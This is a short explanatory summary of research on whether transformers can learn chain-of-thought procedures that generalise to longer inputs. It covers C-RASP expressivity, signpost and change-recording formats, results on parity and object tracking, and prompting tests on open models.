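In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Earlier proofs showed that this lets a transformer simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Kraus and colleagues show that a model that can represent such a procedure may still be unable to learn it in a way that generalises to longer problems. With a fixed alphabet, any task whose reasoning steps can be written as a program in the extended C-RASP belongs to TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using majority votes. Researchers believe that evaluating nested true-or-false formulas lies outside this class.

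There are two obstacles to simulating a Turing machine in C\*-RASP: copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed repeatedly. Kraus and colleagues overcome the first by giving each tape cell a unique label, or signpost, from a growing alphabet. To overcome the second, they have the model write both the old and the new value at each change. If a cell starts at 0, it contains 1 exactly when the changes from 0 to 1 outnumber those from 1 to 0. With both techniques, C\*-RASP can simulate any Turing machine, and the number of steps written grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

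The model can compute parity without signposts. It writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words, and the last is "odd". Each step only compares counts, which C-RASP can do.

Models with 25 million parameters used this format to generalise on parity to twice the training length, while models using a standard chain of thought failed to generalise. When the task was to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, models using signposts succeeded at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved results further. These figures come from the three best random seeds, selected partly by performance on longer inputs, so they show what training can achieve but not its typical results.

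Kraus and colleagues also tried the formats in prompts for Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5, without further training. Signposts generally helped on formulas and rearrangements, especially longer ones. All three models were better at giving the final value of a variable in code when comments recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". However, these comments also repeat the new value beside the variable's name, which could help even a model that does no counting. Testing comments that repeat only the new value would distinguish between the two explanations.
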